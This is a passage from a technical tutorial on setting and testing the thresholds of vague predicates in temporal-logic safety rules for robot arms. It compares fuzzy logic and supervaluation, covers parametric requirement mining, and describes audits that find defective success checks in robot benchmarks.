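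For the kitchen arm, suppose "near" is fully true up to 1 m and falls steadily to 0 at 2 m, and "holding" rises from 0 with no grip to 1 at 5 N. The knife rule then scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6 at the three readings, and 0.2 overall. These are the robustness values with distances divided by 1 m and forces by 5 N. Fuzzy logic therefore removes the units, but the designer has to choose both ends of every slope, and those choices determine how many newtons are treated as equivalent to a metre. Fuzzy logic also discards information about violations, since an arm gripping a knife scores 0 whether the person is 90 cm or 10 cm away.

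Fuzzy degrees capture connections between statements poorly. Suppose Ann is 1.4 m from the gripper and Ben is 1.6 m away, and "near" is true of Ann to degree 0.6 and of Ben to degree 0.4. "Ann is not near" then has degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. "Ben is near and Ann is not" takes the smaller of the two parts' degrees, which are both 0.4, so it is also true to degree 0.4. But it should be plainly false, because Ann is closer and any threshold that includes Ben also includes her.

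If the knife rule is true to degree 0.2, the shield must still either let the movement continue or stop it, so the degree at which it intervenes is another sharp boundary.

### True under every acceptable threshold

Supervaluation, an approach to vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, applies ordinary true-or-false logic at each threshold a competent speaker could accept, say 0.8 to 1.3 m for "near". A statement is true if it holds under every threshold, false if it fails under every one, and otherwise neither. If Ben is no closer than Ann, "Ben is near and Ann is not" is false, as it should be. "Ann is near or she is not" is true even when she stands at 1 m, where neither half is true by itself.

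A safety rule gets a cautious reading if the robot must satisfy it under every acceptable threshold. The knife rule negates "near", so it uses the largest threshold, 1.3 m, while the rule about releasing a cup uses the smallest, 0.8 m. A single range for "near" therefore gives each rule its own strict boundary. Similarly, if speakers could accept any threshold for "holding" from 1 to 5 N, the knife rule uses 1 N.

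At reading 2, with the person 1.2 m from a firmly gripped knife, the knife rule holds under a threshold of 1.1 m and fails under one of 1.25 m, so it is neither true nor false. A shield can't leave the rule undecided, and on the cautious interpretation it must treat the rule as unsatisfied.

When a rule uses a word both plain and negated, checking only the lowest and highest thresholds can miss a violation. Suppose a rule requires a person to be near throughout or not near throughout (G near ∨ G ¬near), and the person moves from 0.9 to 1.2 m away. The rule holds with a threshold of 0.8 m, because the person is never near, and with 1.3 m, because they are always near. With a threshold of 1 m, they start near and end not near, which breaks the rule. A monitor can find such cases by also trying thresholds between the recorded distances. The δ-contraction method, which moves the boundary separately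 for each use of a word, would avoid this search but reject some harmless movements.

The range has edges too, and ordinary usage gives no firmer basis for 1.3 m than it gave for 1 m. For a hazard, the designer also has to extend the range to cover the protective separation distance, which was 1.68 m for an arm moving at 1 m/s.

### The choices that remain

The table compares the approaches at reading 2, where the arm grips the knife with 20 N and the person is 1.2 m away.

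| Approach | Result at reading 2 | What the designer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | the rule holds | one threshold for each predicate |
| Robustness value | the rule holds by 0.2 | the same thresholds, and how many newtons count as a metre |
| Barrier function | the arm may approach at up to 0.4 m/s | the region's boundary, and how fast the robot may approach it |
| Fuzzy logic | the rule is true to degree 0.2 | both ends of each slope, and the degree at which to intervene |
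| Supervaluation, read cautiously | the rule isn't satisfied | the smallest and largest acceptable thresholds |

A designer can combine these. If the barrier function for an arm carrying a knife reaches zero at 1.3 m, the cautious end of the range for "near", the arm slows as it approaches that distance instead of stopping abruptly. At reading 2 it would already be 10 cm too close, so the filter would make it back away.

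## How can a chosen boundary be tested?

A shield's proof of correctness applies only if its labels are right, so a team has to test the boundaries separately. The easiest test requires only recordings of earlier runs.

### Replaying recordings with other thresholds

For this test, the team stores each run's measured distances, forces and labels. It then recomputes the labels at a range of thresholds, rechecks the formula at each one, and counts the runs whose verdict changes. The knife rule requires only the shortest distance in each run between the knife and the person while the arm was holding the knife. Suppose these distances for ten runs are 0.70, 0.88, 0.97, 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.06, 1.40, 1.90 and 2.60 m. With a threshold of 1 m, three runs break the rule. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 m changes one verdict, and raising it to 1.1 m changes four.

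Pek and colleagues ran a small sweep of this kind on drone footage of pedestrians and cyclists near a bookstore. They checked 66 tracked objects against four social-distancing rules twice. In the first check, two objects counted as too close if their boxes in the image overlapped, and in the second, if the boxes were within 15 pixels of each other.

| After coming too close to another object, an object must | Objects obeying, "too close" means overlapping | Objects obeying, "too close" means within 15 pixels |
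|---|---|---|
| keep clear of all others from 1 to 2 s later | 35 | 25 |
| keep clear of all others from 3 to 6 s later | 41 | 30 |
| be clear of all others at some moment within 2 s | 43 | 31 |
| be clear of all others at some moment within 5 s | 49 | 40 |

Widening the definition of "too close" changed between 9 and 12 of the 66 verdicts on each rule. These rules use "too close" only in negated form, so the wider definition could only turn obedience into violation. The difference between the totals therefore equals the number of changed verdicts. If a rule uses a predicate both with and without negation, changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so the team should compare individual verdicts rather than totals.

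A sweep can also show that the choice of threshold changes which robot controller scores higher. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a robot controller with three faster versions that approximate its calculations. Success in one simulated task depended partly on how well two things lined up. For each run, they recorded the smallest alignment tolerance at which it would have passed, keeping the other conditions fixed. At 25 mm, the original succeeded in 31% of runs and one of the faster versions in 36%. At 50 mm, the original succeeded in 58% and the same faster version in 50%.

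Replaying works well for monitors and success tests, which don't influence what the robot does. It is less informative about a shield, because the robot would have moved differently under another threshold. In the ten runs above, the cluster just beyond 1 m could come from a planner that keeps the robot just outside the 1 m boundary. With a threshold of 1.1 m, the planner might have kept the robot beyond 1.1 m without breaking the rule.

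### Finding the value at which a formula just holds

Instead of trying one threshold after another, a program can treat the threshold as an unknown and solve for it. Parametric signal temporal logic allows this by letting symbols stand in for the numbers in an STL formula. The knife rule becomes

G(distance < π → force < f),

where π is the threshold for "near" and f is the threshold for "holding". In the earlier example, the person was 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 m away at three readings, while the grip force was 20, 20 and 2 N. If f is 5 N, the rule holds for every π up to 1.2 m and fails above that. If f is also unknown, the answer is a curve. The limit on π is 0.9 m when f is 2 N or less, and 1.2 m when f is between 2 and 20 N. Above 20 N there is no limit, because the arm never counts as holding anything.

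Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, combine this search with a simulator:

1. An engineer supplies a formula with unknowns, a model of the system and at least one simulated run.
2. A program finds values that make the formula true of every run so far, but would make it false if they were slightly stricter.
3. Another program searches for an input to the model that breaks the formula with those values. It does this by making the robustness value as low as it can.
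4. If it finds one, it adds the new run to the collection and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it reports the values.

Step 2 is fast when the formula is monotonic, meaning that loosening a parameter never makes a true formula false. The program can then halve the range repeatedly, narrowing 4 m to 1 cm in nine trials. A formula is always monotonic in the threshold of a predicate that has a single polarity. For other formulas, Jin and colleagues use an automatic solver to look for a proof of monotonicity, though they show that no method can decide whether every formula is monotonic. Halving would be unsafe for the earlier rule that a person must be near throughout or not near throughout, because that rule held at thresholds of 0.8 and 1.3 m but failed at 1 m.

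One test used a model of a car with a four-speed automatic gearbox. The formula stated that the car can't reach 100 mph within a certain time while keeping its engine below a certain speed, and the program had to find both limits. When it minimised the time first, it found a limit of 12.2 s after 340 simulations. When it started with the engine speed, it found a gentler run that took about 50 s. Both answers are correct, so the engineer has to decide which quantity matters more. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) also notes that binary search implicitly favours one parameter, and instead handles all of them in a single optimisation.

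The result is only as good as the search in step 3. Jin and colleagues also searched for the shortest time that the gearbox stays in second gear, and found 1.05 s when they started from 5 random points, 0.14 s from 100 and 0.06 s from 1,000. A gear number is a whole number, so small changes to the input usually don't change the robustness value, and the search has no direction to follow. A yes-or-no flag for "holding" would cause the same problem, which is a reason to search on grip force instead.

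In an industrial model of a diesel engine, the program searched for the time by which a pressure settles. It found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating almost to the end of the simulation. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, and the team traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table.

A threshold mined from recordings describes how the robot already behaves, which may not be safe. If recordings of the kitchen arm give a limit of 0.8 m but the stopping calculation requires 0.93 m, the arm has been working too close to people, and a safety rule with a 0.8 m threshold would allow it to continue.

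Learning a formula from good examples has a similar weakness. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, took 30 demonstrations of an arm moving an object past three obstacles. Their program kept spatial relations that were true of every demonstration and gave each the largest margin that all 30 allowed. Of the twelve relations it kept, eleven have to hold only "eventually" and one has to hold "always". An arm could satisfy "eventually above the obstacle" and still hit it a moment later. Some mining methods do not learn the distance at all. Liu, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots*, derive formulas from videos but take the distance at which two objects count as neighbours as given.

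### Scenes close to the boundary

Ordinary recordings may contain few borderline cases, so a team should create some. It can place objects so that the measured quantity falls just above or just below the threshold, then vary whatever the definition ignores, such as tilt or support. For each scene, the team compares the definition's label with the answers of people who see a picture but not the code, and with the result of a physical test. For a ladle in a mug, the team could slide the mug and see whether the ladle moves with it.

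The team could test "near" by running a padded dummy on a rail towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, with a blunt bar in place of the knife. Suppose "near" turns on at 1 m while the arm is approaching at 0.5 m/s. On the earlier figures, the dummy covers 64 cm and the arm 12.5 cm before the arm stops, so about 23 cm should remain. Sensor and position errors could reduce that gap by another 16 cm, to about 7 cm. If less than 7 cm remains, either the arm is stopping more slowly than assumed or one of the allowances is too small.

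When people's judgments differ from the physical test result, a predicate for instructions should follow the judgments, and one for a safety rule should follow the test. People will also disagree close to a boundary, so the team should record the spread of their answers. Woo and colleagues found close agreement on clear examples, which doesn't show how well people would agree about a ladle that is half out of a mug.

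In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated much of this testing for code that decides whether a simulated robot has done its task. A language model reads the instruction and the code, lists separately what each requires, and proposes up to four scenes that might meet one set of requirements but not the other. It then builds the scenes in the simulator and runs the original code on them. A second model receives the instruction, pictures of the scene and the code's verdict, but not the code itself, and judges whether the verdict is wrong.

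Across 142 tasks in three benchmarks, the first model proposed 568 scenes, and the code gave the predicted verdict in 183. After review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained, in 49 of the tasks. Two people checked all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. On average, each task took 18 minutes and cost $0.78.

| Cause of the defect | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
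| Code leaves out a condition in the instruction | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Code adds a condition that the instruction doesn't contain | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Code reads an indirect signal instead of the physical state | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Region or threshold is too generous | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Condition holds only for a moment | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Forty of the defects let a robot pass without doing the task, and 21 made a robot fail even though it had done the task. In RoboCasa365, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as inside it. RoboTwin's code uses the last command sent to a gripper to determine whether it is open, so a computer mouse counted as placed on a stand while the fingers were still holding it 21 cm up. In RoboDojo, the digit 8 failed if it was upside down.

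Song and colleagues then repaired the code and used both versions to judge the same runs of existing controllers. On all 50 RoboTwin tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed, depending on the controller. The share reached 6.1% on RoboCasa365 and 9.1% on RoboDojo, but those tests used only tasks with known defects, so the rates for the whole benchmarks are probably lower. The 9.1% represents only about ten runs. No ranking changed on any of the three benchmarks.

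Errors on single tasks can be much larger than the averages. In one task, a robot has to press a bell, and the simulator can register contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm. After the repair, one controller's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and another's fell to zero because its gripper never touched the bell.

This audit counted only defects that were obvious in the pictures, so it can expose a wrong definition but can't show whether a tolerance of 3 cm should have been 2 cm. A physical test in a simulator can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found a simulated hammer with a mass of 1 g, when a real one is about 600 g. Correcting the mass cut the original controller's success rate in the hammering task from 79% to 27%. A simulated knife that was much too light would likewise make a weak grip look secure.

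### Trajectories that obey the rule and still do harm

A robot can exploit a badly placed boundary, so a team should look for such behaviour before the robot finds it. The team first describes the harm in a second formula that doesn't use the labels under test. For the knife rule φ, this could be ψ, which requires the blade to stay more than 5 cm from the person's body at all times. The simulator evaluates φ from simulated sensor readings and ψ from the true positions. The search then tries to make

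max(−ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))

as small as possible, where ρ is the robustness value. A negative result means that the trajectory satisfies the rule and does the harm. If the rule holds by 0.2 and the blade comes within 2 cm of the person, the result is max(−0.2, −0.03) = −0.03. If the same trajectory breaks the rule by 0.1, the result is 0.1, because the rule has already caught the problem. The program that Jin and colleagues use in step 3 could carry out this search, since it amounts to looking for a violation of φ → ψ.

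Such a search might find that the arm can throw a knife. Suppose the arm swings towards a person at 2.5 m/s and opens its fingers 1.05 m away, with the knife 90 cm above the floor. The knife falls for 0.43 s and travels 1.07 m horizontally, so it lands at the person's feet. If "near" begins at 1 m and "holding" ends when the fingers open, the arm has never broken the rule. For this example, ψ must also cover the knife after release. The rule would catch this throw if a falling knife still counted as held and "near" were measured from the blade.

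Chen and colleagues found a harmless false success in a task where a robot had to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. One of the faster controllers knocked a bottle off the table without ever grasping it, the bottle rolled into the region that counted as the bin, and the code recorded a success. They discovered this by plotting the bottle's path against that region. They fixed it by requiring the gripper to have been above the bin during the 250 ms before the bottle enters it. The faster controller's success rate then fell from 28% to 22%, while the original controller's stayed at 24%.

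Checking a run against only the original formula can't reveal these cases. *SENTINEL*, which relies on the simulator's labels, would count such a run as safe.

A search that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety, as the gearbox example shows. Random trials give clearer evidence because they bound the rate of harm. If 300 independent runs that resemble real use produce no harm, the true rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. The search also depends on ψ, and its 5 cm threshold also needs to be justified.

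### What a monitor can check during operation

A monitor can keep testing the boundary while the robot works. Pek and colleagues demonstrated this on two tabletop tasks, which a person performed while a camera tracked markers on the objects. In one, the person had to push red and green blocks to their goals through a passage between two blue blocks. When the person moved the blue blocks during the task, the monitor used the new passage from then on.

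The robustness value of the whole rule was less informative. It stayed flat while the person pushed one red block towards its goal, because the other red block was further away and determined the value. The monitor therefore also reports a value for each part of the formula.

In the other task, the person was allowed to move a plate only after putting cookies and an orange on it. The monitor accepted a correct run. The researchers then changed the rule to require the orange to be left of the cookies, and the monitor reported a violation when the person moved the plate without arranging them that way.

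The times below are for a quad-core 2 GHz computer.

| Task | Pictures per second | Time available per picture | Time used per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 30 | 33 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Block pushing | 10 | 100 ms | 12.7 ms |
| Pick and place | 30 | 33 ms | 71.2 ms |
| Pick and place | 10 | 100 ms | 16.0 ms |

At 30 pictures a second, the monitor barely kept up with the blocks and would have fallen behind on the plate. At 10 pictures a second it kept up easily, but it misses more of the motion between pictures.

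The plate task also shows why a successful demonstration isn't enough to test a boundary. As printed, the definition of "moved" is true when the plate lies within its previous outline enlarged by 25 pixels, which describes a plate that has hardly moved. A "not" is presumably missing, since the monitor did detect the movement. Even with the "not", the plate must shift by more than 25 pixels between two pictures to count as moved. At 30 pictures a second, the monitor would never detect a plate sliding at 700 pixels a second. A boundary test with a slowly moving plate would reveal this.

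### What to write down

A written specification for each predicate would reveal many of these errors before any test. In the audit by Song and colleagues, 29 of the 61 defects involved an indirect signal, a region that was too large or a condition that held only for a moment, all of which concern choices that a specification should state. The table gives an example for the knife rule, using the earlier figures for the arm and a camera that takes 50 pictures a second.

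| Item | Entry for near(gripper, person) |
|---|---|
| Rule it serves | G(near → ¬holding). "Near" is negated, so any allowance for error must enlarge it |
| Quantity measured | Shortest distance between the two surfaces |
| Reference points | Any part of the blade, fingers or hand, to any part of the person's body |
| Units | Metres |
| Threshold and reason | 0.77 m, because the person can walk 0.64 m and the arm can move 0.13 m before it stops. Valid for arm speeds up to 0.5 m/s |
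| Margin | 0.20 m, made up of 10 cm for intrusion before detection, 6 cm for position errors and 4 cm for motion between pictures |
| Switching rule | On below 1 m (0.97 m rounded up), off at 1.4 m, on at start-up |
| Missing data | On whenever the camera has no current position for the person or can't see the whole area around the arm |

Keeping the threshold and the margin in separate rows stops a second programmer from adding the same 5 cm again. An engineer can also use the reason to tell when the number is out of date. If the arm gets a heavier gripper and takes longer to stop, the 0.77 m is wrong, even though the code still runs.

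The team should store its boundary scenes with the specification and rerun them after every change. Song and colleagues do this with the scenes that exposed 61 defects. They also check that the repaired code still accepts 1,233 expert runs, because a stricter test can easily reject good runs.
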